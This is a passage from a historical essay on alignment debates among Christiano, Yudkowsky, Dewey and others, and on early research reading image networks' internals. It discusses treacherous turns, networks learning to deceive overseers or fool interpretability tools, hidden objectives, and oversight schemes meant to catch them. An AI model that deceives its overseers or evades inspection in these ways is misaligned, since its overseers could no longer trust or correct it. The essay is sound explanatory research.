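Taylor moved away from the agenda partly because she tried to work out, in November and December 2016, why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. Christiano was more hopeful, though not because he thought the danger was smaller, and Taylor's account begins with what the two agreed on. Both thought that a highly intelligent system could have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that very capable systems would acquire resources and deceive their operators by default. They also thought that for most objectives that sound useful, the option with the highest score is something strange and harmful, and that patching one such failure would usually lead to another.

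They differed on whether intelligence has simple principles. Taylor attributed to MIRI the view that things often look messy only because nobody has found their principles yet. Principles like those in Shannon's account of chess let people explain a program's move by reasoning they could have followed themselves. If a designer instead uses a neural network to predict mathematical facts, the method for reasoning about uncertain mathematics stays hidden inside the network. Researchers at MIRI found it hard to imagine what other than an account like Shannon's could justify believing that a system is aligned.

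Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in the way biology is. Evolution is a simple, powerful idea, but it does not reduce an organism to a few rules. Researchers had often tried to write down how people think, but the resulting programs were not always the most capable. Deep learning suggested that systems usually get good rules of reasoning by learning them.

These views are less opposed than they look, because there could be a simple theory of ideal reasoning even if every practical reasoner relies on many messy shortcuts. The success of deep learning is good evidence about how people will build capable systems, but weaker evidence about whether simple principles exist. On Christiano's view, the messiness of good reasoning makes prosaic AGI likely, but it also means that a network that has learned to reason well is probably messy inside and so harder to inspect.

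They also disagreed about what to assume when nobody has found a solution or proved that none exists. In Christiano's experience, technical problems almost always turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a clear reason, so he thought the way to make progress was to propose solutions, look for the reason they fail, and repeat. He admitted exceptions, such as the large family of puzzles called NP-complete problems. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for solving them, but nobody has been able to show why.

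Taylor's example of a clear obstruction is that statistical guarantees about a trained model, like those from random tests, fail when new inputs can be distinguished from the old ones. No one can tell from the training data which models will go wrong on the new inputs. This obstruction applies to someone who has only the inputs and outputs. Inspecting the weights would provide more information, if anyone can read them.

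Taylor found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling, and was "somewhat optimistic" about Christiano's plan to turn any AI technique into an aligned version of itself. She thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that finding one good AI system is far easier than finding a way to align every system people might build. Christiano's plan relied on a claim about all possible systems, although he had criticised MIRI for making a similarly broad claim about possible solutions.

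### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about these questions, replied to Taylor in early 2017 that he was more pessimistic than either side. He thought people might need a great deal of help and protection to work out what they really value, and that nobody understood how philosophical progress happens well enough to provide these. He also thought an aligned AI would be more expensive to design, maintain and secure than a system with a simple goal, because it would have to contain something as complicated as human values, or a link to a human controller.

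Christiano granted that alignment would take extra work but saw no reason to assume that it would take much. It might add 1,000% to the work of building a system, or 0.1%. He was aiming for extra work that grows more slowly than the system itself. If it grew as the square root, for example, a million-hour project would need only a thousand more hours.

Dai also doubted that the search for obstructions would produce anything clear. He argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so there is unlikely to be a neat proof that people cannot build one. People would probably just take longer to build one, for many untidy reasons. Even a successful proof would cover a tiny part of the possible designs, and those who needed convincing would assume that some other design was safe. Christiano answered that it would be enough to show that one line of research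 was dangerous, because people could then avoid it or take precautions. Dai replied that two techniques might each have a known recipe for safe use while their combination had none. Christiano planned to handle combinations as they came up, and conceded that the programme had little chance without new concepts. He also took one possible obstruction seriously. A system that models how people judge translations, and then searches for the translation they would rate highest, might be impossible to make safe without losing its efficiency.

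Taylor predicted that if Christiano's approach was doomed, within ten years people would have built aligned versions of many algorithms and found each time that the aligned version was weaker, because it left out some source of power. She thought this would be nearly as informative as a proof.

Another commenter argued that nobody could claim to have solved alignment without a mathematical theory, or at least a precise and well-supported conjecture, that explains why a system is safe. The commenter thought informal evidence could not be trusted because a treacherous turn would look like good behaviour until it was too late. Christiano disagreed, writing that the possibility of a treacherous turn undermines some informal arguments, but that an analysis could still rule it out by tracking what the system is optimising, including whether anything in it is optimised to mislead the people watching.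 For a trained network, this probably requires looking inside it.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's approach

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's theoretical research in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and settled on a short one. The case was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, that at some point people may be unable to intervene, and that designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, even minor ones of which are likely to be catastrophic.

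Dewey agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that gave them confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would supply that description. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. One might in theory describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner, but the description could be too far removed from the network to explain how it works or might fail.

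Dewey also gave weight to the research's lack of strong supporters in the field. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of the papers, and the reviewers saw little potential in them for reducing the risk. Dewey acknowledged that this kind of evidence can mislead, since most philosophers had ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was very good philosophy. He gave about a 20% chance that the research, if it matured and little else was done, would significantly help people build aligned AI, and lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. He still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, because few others would do the work and because he respected the judgement of the people who believed in it.

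Soares replied that MIRI did not expect a general AI to need perfect code or a proof of safety. He drew a comparison with a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor at the time but was still causing security holes decades later. He thought that if a careful team failed, the most likely outcomes were that it could not build a general AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it.

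Dewey's preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano. Researchers would train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed, which seemed unlikely. The system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague model includes the fact that people do not want to be killed.

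The argument depends on people being able to tell whether the system is actually reasoning in the approved way. If they see only the steps it shows them, they are in B's position with the cat pictures. Dewey noted that little work had been done on the approach, and was about 75% confident that it was more promising than MIRI's. He expected failures in early systems to reveal many of the unknown problems in time for researchers to respond, but was fairly sure that treacherous turns would not be among the problems revealed.

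## 2013 to 2019: the first attempts to read what image networks had learned

While Christiano and MIRI argued about whether anyone could align neural networks, other researchers, many of them at Google or MIT, were looking inside networks that classify photographs. Their main examples included AlexNet, from 2012, and GoogLeNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2014. Both are tiny compared with the largest current models, but this work was most of the evidence people had in 2019 about whether anyone could read what a deep network had learned.

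These networks mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "steam locomotive" and "great white shark". They are convolutional, which means that each unit covers a small patch of the picture and the network applies it with the same weights at every position, producing a map of where the unit is active. Only the first layer connects directly to pixels, so Pomerleau's trick of drawing the weights as a picture works only there. Researchers needed another way to find out what in a picture a deeper unit responds to.

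### Single neurons and random directions

The simplest way to find out what a unit in an image network detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers often found that these photographs had something in common, and took that to be what the unit detects. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that this was weak evidence, because the method seemed to work just as well for random mixtures of units.

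If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in some layer, one can treat it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a list of numbers $v$, and the score of an image along it is

$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

Looking at a single unit means choosing a $v$ that is 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. Szegedy and colleagues tried both single units and random choices of $v$, and for each they picked out the highest-scoring images from a set the network had not trained on. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit all had a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. If so, a list of what each neuron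 detects would be an arbitrary way to describe a network.

This test was informal. Szegedy and colleagues published rows of images and judged by eye that each row had a common theme. People can usually find something that ten pictures have in common, but the researchers did not count how often rows had a theme or ask anyone who didn't know which rows came from single units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They put together a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions carrying each label:

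$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the region where unit $k$ is highly active, $L_c$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04.

The threshold is less lenient than it sounds. If the two regions have the same area, an overlap of about 8% is enough, but each unit marks only 0.5% of positions, so even a perfect detector of something that covers 5% of the pixels could score only about 0.1. Moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

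Their main experiment used an AlexNet trained to recognise places, whose last convolutional layer has 256 units. They rotated the space, replacing the 256 unit directions with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. A rotation $Q$ destroys no information. If the original network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f(x)$ is the output of this layer, then a network that turns the rotated activations back before continuing gives exactly the same answers:

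$$g\big(Q^{T}Q f(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big).$$

Randomly rotating the network's representation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If random directions were as meaningful as individual units, the number should have stayed about the same.

This is good evidence that the units in that layer were special. It also means two networks can behave identically while one is much easier to read, so people may be able to make a network more readable without making it worse. But good performance doesn't guarantee readability. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably.

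Their comparison of networks was somewhat encouraging about depth. ResNet, the deepest network they ranked, had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts, and AlexNet had the fewest. But they counted concepts rather than the share of units that matched one, and that measure favours layers with more units. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors, though widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

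The best figures for the share of units that people can interpret come from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). Raters on a crowdworking site looked at 15 images per unit, with the active regions highlighted, and accepted a description written by a person for 194 of the layer's 256 units, or 76%. Of these 194 units, 114 were object detectors. Raters accepted the automatic method's label for 71% of the 194, or a little over half of the layer.

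The automatic labels had two other weaknesses. A unit that detected something missing from the list of 1,197 concepts got a poor score, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged. They also kept only the best match when a unit passed the threshold for several concepts, so a unit that responded to both cats and cars might be labeled a cat detector.

A good label for a unit also does not show that the network relies on that unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) still treated a single unit's contribution to accuracy as an open question. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reported many interpretable units in newer models, but described training networks to separate concepts more cleanly as an unsolved problem.

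### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Photographs can mislead because things in them occur together. Suppose the network in the tank story had a unit that detected clouds. The photographs that activated it most would all contain tanks, and an inspector might well call the unit a tank detector.

Feature visualization avoids this by generating an image instead of finding one. The idea dates from 2009. Early attempts at Google produced psychedelic images, and artists began using the code after Google released it as DeepDream in 2015, according to Olah and Satyanarayan's 2018 blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explained how to make the images much clearer.

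The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The network calculates $a(x)$, the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$. Back-propagation then works out, for every pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower this activation. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x a$ stands for the list of every pixel's effect, and $\eta$ is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated a refined version of this step 2,560 times for each picture.

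In this bare form the method fails, because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. Szegedy and colleagues had found something closely related in 2013, when they changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice and AlexNet classified them all as ostriches. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs, so an unrestricted search for a high activation usually finds an image that doesn't. The unit does respond to these patterns, but that reveals little about how it responds to ordinary pictures.

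Researchers therefore constrain the search. In general terms they maximise

$$a(x)-\lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. One such penalty is for large differences between neighbouring pixels. It removes the noise, but also discourages genuine edges. Another approach is to move the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive the movement can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5%. A much stronger constraint is to train a second network on real photographs and allow only images of the kind it produces.

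The choice of constraint affects what the picture proves. If a generator trained on photographs draws a whole dog, the unit may respond only to the ear, and the generator may have added the rest because ears and dogs appeared together in its training photographs. Shifting and rotating the image adds no information about ears, so an ear that appears is good evidence that the unit responds to shapes like that, even if the picture looks less like a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used these weaker constraints, which seems right if the aim is to learn about the network rather than to produce attractive images.

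Even a clear picture shows only one input that activates the unit. One picture that researchers generated for a unit looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. They then generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled fur. The extra pictures showed that the first interpretation was too narrow, but no number of them could show that the unit responds to nothing else.

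Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a rough progression in the pictures the method produced throughout GoogLeNet, from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

### Neurons with several meanings

Generating varied pictures for a unit also revealed a more serious problem: some units responded to several unrelated features. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to many kinds of ball, which is still a single idea, but another responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) called such neurons "poly-semantic", and "polysemantic neuron" is now the usual term.

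In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found a unit whose visualization was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of the starting image. They also found many units that mixed different concepts in some of the layers they examined, and wrote that their evidence showed "how little we know" about what these units do.

If a polysemantic neuron responds to both cats and cars, an inspector cannot tell from its activity alone which one the network has detected. Such neurons cause even more trouble for someone trying to show that a network does *not* represent something. If a feature is spread over many neurons that all respond more strongly to other things, an inspector could label every neuron correctly and never find it.

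Research on language had already suggested how this might happen. Language programs commonly represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. A word like "tie" has only one vector, though it can mean an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate meanings would have had:

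$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{match}}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{fasten}}$$

In their theory, the weights depend on how often people use each meaning. If a word has two meanings and people use the first 60% of the time, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

They tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They took pairs of ordinary words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the made-up words. The original words already had vectors, so they could calculate what the sum should be. They compared the predicted and learned vectors by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine averaged about 0.9 with ten pairs and was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered some 90% of the vocabulary.

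Splitting a vector into its meanings is harder, because any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by splitting all the word vectors at once. They used a technique called sparse coding to look for a single list of about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is close to a sum of at most five of them. A clothing direction then has to work for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which rules out most of the arbitrary splits.

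For "tie", one of the five directions was near "trousers" and "waistcoat", and another was near "goalless" and "equaliser". A third was near "operatic" and "soprano", which was a mistake. The researchers noted that the last direction or two for a word were often wrong. In a harder test, the method had to pick the real meanings of an ambiguous word from 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the real meanings, roughly matching the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers.

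### How features can share neurons

A 300-dimensional space can hold at most 300 mutually perpendicular directions, so 2,000 directions cannot fit without some overlap. A smaller example shows the problem this overlap causes.

Take a layer of two neurons and three features. Let the neurons take negative as well as positive values, as ALVINN's did, and give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

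$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The activations of the two neurons are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read feature $j$, a later layer multiplies the activations by the numbers in $d_j$ and adds the results. When only one feature is present, the reading is 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A threshold that turns negative numbers into 0 then removes the false readings.

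| Features present | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the threshold still removes the absent one, but each of the other two registers at half its true strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out and no signal is left. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together.

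This layer would confuse someone who examined it one neuron at a time. The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so both look polysemantic, even though each feature has a definite direction.

Larger layers have much more room. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.06 when $d=300$. If $k$ features are present at full strength, the false reading on an absent one is typically about

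$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

That is 0.1 for three features, which a threshold slightly above 0 can mostly remove. For 75 features it is 0.5, and the readings become unreliable.

This account depends on the threshold. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that it is hard to see how a purely linear network could use overlapping directions without the interference harming its performance. But thresholds also make a network harder to inspect. Scaling up activations without changing their direction can switch later neurons on or off, so the direction alone doesn't determine what the network will do.

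In 2019 this was only a possible explanation of the cat-and-car neuron. The word vectors were encouraging, but a word's vector always contains all its meanings, whereas the features present in an image network change with each picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had admitted in 2017 that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones existed. Researchers took up the idea in experiments on superposition in 2022 and in later work with sparse autoencoders, after what Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called "a serious roadblock".

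### From single neurons to the whole network

A collection of neuron pictures does not explain how a network reaches a decision. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined the pictures with estimates of each unit's influence. If $a_k$ is a unit's activation and $y$ is the score for a category, they estimated the unit's contribution as

$$a_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k},$$

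the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, one can then see a picture of a floppy-ear detector, where in the photograph it was active, and roughly how much it added to the score for "Labrador retriever". This estimate assumes that the rest of the network behaves like a straight line near that point, which is safer over one layer than over many.

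The amount of information soon became a problem. A layer of GoogLeNet has hundreds of detectors, or tens of thousands of neurons counting each position in the image separately. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought it would take hours to understand all the detectors that slightly affect one classification. They reduced the number by grouping neurons that tended to be active together, but every image needed new groups and the grouping lost information. These limitations are reasonable when explaining one classification but more serious when looking for rare faults, since a feature that matters on one input in a billion will have little effect on nearly every image and is easy to leave out.

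"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons that were not yet known. The clarity of the paper's examples is therefore weak evidence that other networks can be read as easily.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues mention safety directly in their article, and thank Christiano and Dewey for conversations about it. They suggested that people might use such tools to give a network feedback on how it reaches its decisions, so that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. This is close to what Christiano wanted from informed oversight. But they warned that a network trained to look good in the interface might learn to fool the people using it. The overseer of the cat pictures would then have the same problem with the network's internals.

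Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to show a whole layer at once. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They then used a program to arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and used feature visualization to draw the average. One part of the atlas showed animal heads, another showed lettering, and in one area the pictures changed gradually from water to beach to rocky cliffs.

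The atlas was most informative when Carter and colleagues compared two categories. One picture that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round and metallic that also counted towards "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Similarly, a picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" also counted towards "baseball". The researchers guessed that the network responded similarly to a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

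They tested the guess by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer changed to great white shark, then to baseball when they enlarged the baseball. They next tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the top answer changed to the intended category for about two in five photographs. This rose to about half when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the answers were not changing just because a patch covered part of the original object.

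This is the strongest result of the period for anyone who wants to use inspection for safety. Pomerleau explained the swerve after it had happened, whereas Carter and colleagues found a fault by looking inside the network, then predicted how to trigger it. The result was still modest. Some comparisons revealed no useful patch, and noodles were less effective at getting the network to classify a frying pan as a wok. They tested only one network, and noted that patches designed by an automatic search were far more reliable.

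A more important limitation for alignment is that the atlas shows only activations that occur in the sample. Like random testing, it would almost certainly miss behaviour that only very rare inputs trigger.

### What each side could conclude by 2019

By 2019 Yudkowsky's old view that neural networks are hard to make readable was too pessimistic about image classifiers. Although nobody had designed these networks to be readable, people could describe most of the units in some layers and had used what they saw to make correct predictions. People who thought networks were readable in principle could also cite the word vectors as a sign that the problem of polysemantic neurons might be solvable.

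A sceptic could accept all of this and still worry. Raters had found no acceptable description for about a quarter of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and nobody had fully explained even one of these networks. Carter and colleagues had found specific faults but had not shown that there were no others. Image classifiers also had no plans and no reason to mislead an inspector. They were unusually easy to study, because researchers could draw what their units detected. A picture of a floppy ear is easy to recognise, but it was not obvious what researchers would draw, or look for, if a unit represented part of a plan.

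## 2018: Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano's reply and MIRI's search for another foundation

In March 2018 Yudkowsky summarised why he did not expect Christiano's approach to produce an aligned AI. MIRI published the summary in May, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). Much of it concerns the details of Christiano's scheme, but one objection applies to any system that people train by scoring its output.

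Yudkowsky called this problem "X-and-only-X". Suppose a team trains an AI to write programs that solve Rubik's Cubes, and scores each program by running it on scrambled cubes and counting the moves. A program with an excellent score might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the chips emit mobile phone signals. The team can easily check that the program solves cubes (X), but the score does not measure whether the program is optimised for X and nothing else.

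This problem differs from that of rare faults, which the right test can expose. A test drive over a bridge would have revealed ALVINN's reliance on grass. The program with the hidden transmitter could solve all of the Rubik's Cube's about 43 quintillion positions, so checking its solutions would not reveal the transmitter. A tester who thought of phone signals could hold a receiver next to the computer, but Yudkowsky was worried about all the subtle Ys that nobody thinks to look for.

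He thought the problem would also give careless teams an advantage. They could train on the cube-solving score and stop there, while a careful team would have to solve new basic problems first. He did not consider these problems unsolvable, but found it extremely plausible that alignment difficulties would together add two years to a project.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. In his terms, training optimises the AI only for X but can produce an AI that is itself optimising for Y, so its actions serve both. If that is right, the AI that wrote the program should contain some trace of Y, even when nobody can find one in the program.

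### Building an overseer out of weaker systems

Yudkowsky saw one real attraction in Christiano's idea of training a system to imitate a person. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden aims that the person lacked. But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that a scholar cannot tell apart from the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly might therefore already be a dangerous superintelligence.

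An inexact imitation does not carry the same guarantee. If the only test is whether people can tell the copy from the original, the copy may do anything that people cannot detect. Christiano agreed, and said he was not relying on perfect imitation.

His plan was to build a strong overseer out of weaker agents. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of a trained assistant, and combines the answers. Christiano called this amplification. Together, the person and the copies should be more capable than any one assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to do what this team does, but faster, and repeat the process with copies of the new one. In every round, the team oversees the assistant in training and is meant to be smarter than it.

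Yudkowsky doubted that the team would inherit the good intentions of its members. He imagined assistants who could each learn algebra in a day but worked for only one day, and asked how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following small instructions that none of them understood, he argued, none of them could tell whether the result served a good purpose. Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and hoped to combine the assistants without adding any. He thought experiments were needed to find out whether people can divide difficult thinking in this way.

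Even if amplification worked, it would not solve X-and-only-X, so Christiano proposed two further steps for that problem. The first, informed oversight, would give the overseer enough insight into a system's reasoning to judge its actions. He suggested that the system might share weights with another that generates explanations. The second step was reliability, or good worst-case performance. The overseer would search for situations in which the system is likely to do serious harm, seek a proof that there are none, or understand the system's internals well enough to see why it will not do such harm.

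With informed oversight, an overseer who examines the cube program can recognise the transmitter. Reliability covers the programs that the AI writes later, when no overseer is checking or when one bad action would do irreversible damage before anyone could respond. Daniel Ziegler still credited Christiano with dividing the alignment problem this way in a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

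Christiano called both steps hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He told Yudkowsky that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. His optimism therefore depended on inspection, because informed oversight requires insight into what a system is thinking, whatever method provides it.

### Why Christiano gave up on comparing outputs

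In earlier conversations Christiano had suggested a way to catch bad systems without looking inside them. People would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, so that at least one was likely to be honest. When the predictors disagreed, a real person would do the task, and the predictors that had given the person's response too low a probability would be dropped.

Yudkowsky worked out roughly how much this might cost. Imagine a system that sends a quadrillion messages between simulated people, and a dishonest predictor that wants to replace one in a million of them, or a billion in total. To do so it must shift only a millionth of its probability from real messages to fake ones. Each comparison with a real person then reduces the odds that it is honest by a factor of $1-10^{-6}$. After $n$ comparisons, the factor is

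$$(1-10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/10^6}.$$

A million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of only about 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of a thousand, and Yudkowsky thought 14 million would be needed to rule out predictors that were merely lucky. Each comparison takes a day of somebody's thinking, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thought a cleverer method would probably need only a few comparisons for each bad predictor. But running a million predictors might also make the system a million times slower, which he agreed was unacceptable. He had become quite pessimistic about the whole approach, and more optimistic about verification and transparency.

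As with random tests, a system that misbehaves rarely enough leaves very little evidence in its outputs, even when people can compare them with the right answers.

### Three ways to prevent the worst failures

In February 2018 Christiano published an essay on the three approaches he now considered most promising: adversarial training, verification and transparency. None was new, and he wrote as an outsider to all three fields. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, rather than with ordinary mistakes. He also assumed an overseer significantly smarter than the system, which amplification was supposed to provide. He thought other researchers were so pessimistic partly because they imagined overseeing something much smarter than themselves.

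**Adversarial training** uses a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs that make the first one fail catastrophically. People add these inputs to the training data and repeat the search until the adversary finds no more, but it may miss some. Christiano gave the example of a system whose $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. If people then deploy a million copies, and each encounters new situations as fast as the adversary did, one of them will reach the 30th failure in about 18 minutes.

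Adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the ordinary training score would be simpler. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this would guarantee acceptable behaviour only on average, and only as long as the situations the system meets in use resemble those in training.

**Verification** means proving that no input in some range can cause a failure. One way to do this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a unit that computes $2x_1-x_2$, and suppose that any output above 1 would be dangerous. Then

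$$0.2\le x_1\le 0.4,\quad 0\le x_2\le 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.1\le 2x_1-x_2\le 0.8.$$

This covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them, but the ranges can become too wide. If two units each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. From the two units' ranges alone, one can prove only that it lies between −1 and 1. In a deep network this extra width can build up from layer to layer until the proof fails, even though the network is safe.

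Christiano thought complexity might be manageable if people trained a network to make the proof easier, and proved only an undemanding property that it satisfied by a wide margin. Stating the property was the more serious problem. "Never turn the wheels sharply at high speed" is easy to write as a condition on numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "never manipulate the operators". He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer to define acceptable behaviour, then proving that a faster system always meets that definition. People would still need a way to obtain the trusted model, and he did not think any of his ideas for stating the property was satisfactory alone.

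**Transparency** was the approach most relevant to the dispute. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem, so aliens who test only their behaviour conclude they are reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

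He hoped this would be feasible because training makes part of a network intelligent only by rewarding what that part does on the training examples, so a part that is never active in training doesn't improve. Planning to cause harm requires intelligence, so it should rely on parts that are also active in training, where they do something else. If so, inspectors can study the network on its training data and need not consider every possible input.

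Methods such as activation atlases show only the activations that occur in a sample. If Christiano was right, this limits a search for a dangerous plan less than a search for an ordinary error. But people could find the relevant part of a network without understanding it. A network that is good at predicting what its overseer will approve of needs that ability for honest work, and could also use it to deceive. Christiano warned that his argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

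A commenter thought that transparency would add some safety but could not guarantee it, since nobody could show that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. Using the tools to fix failures can also make matters worse. Christiano wrote that if people keep retraining a network whenever they see a dangerous thought, they may remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they cannot. He thought that anyone who was unsure of their methods and found even one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

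Christiano hoped to combine the three approaches because they have different weaknesses. For example, an adversary might use transparency to decide where to search, instead of having to find a rare input by luck. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment, was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if interpretability tools were strong, but much less so if success also depended on methods such as verification, which he thought unlikely to scale far enough.

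Researchers outside alignment were working on related problems. DeepMind (2019) described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove bugs in trained models. All three were useful for systems far less capable than a superintelligence, so Christiano could expect people who did not share his worries to make progress on two of his approaches.

### What Yudkowsky expected to find inside a network

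Yudkowsky wrote little about reading networks in his published challenge, but said more later in 2018, in a long comment on an explanation of Christiano's agenda. He expected a network trained to do X to mostly do X, but with "weird squiggles", his term for small regions where its behaviour departs from what people intended. His evidence was adversarial examples, like the slightly altered photographs that AlexNet classified as ostriches. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He also thought they would be more dangerous in a powerful system, because searching for unusual ways to reach its goal would lead it to unusual inputs.

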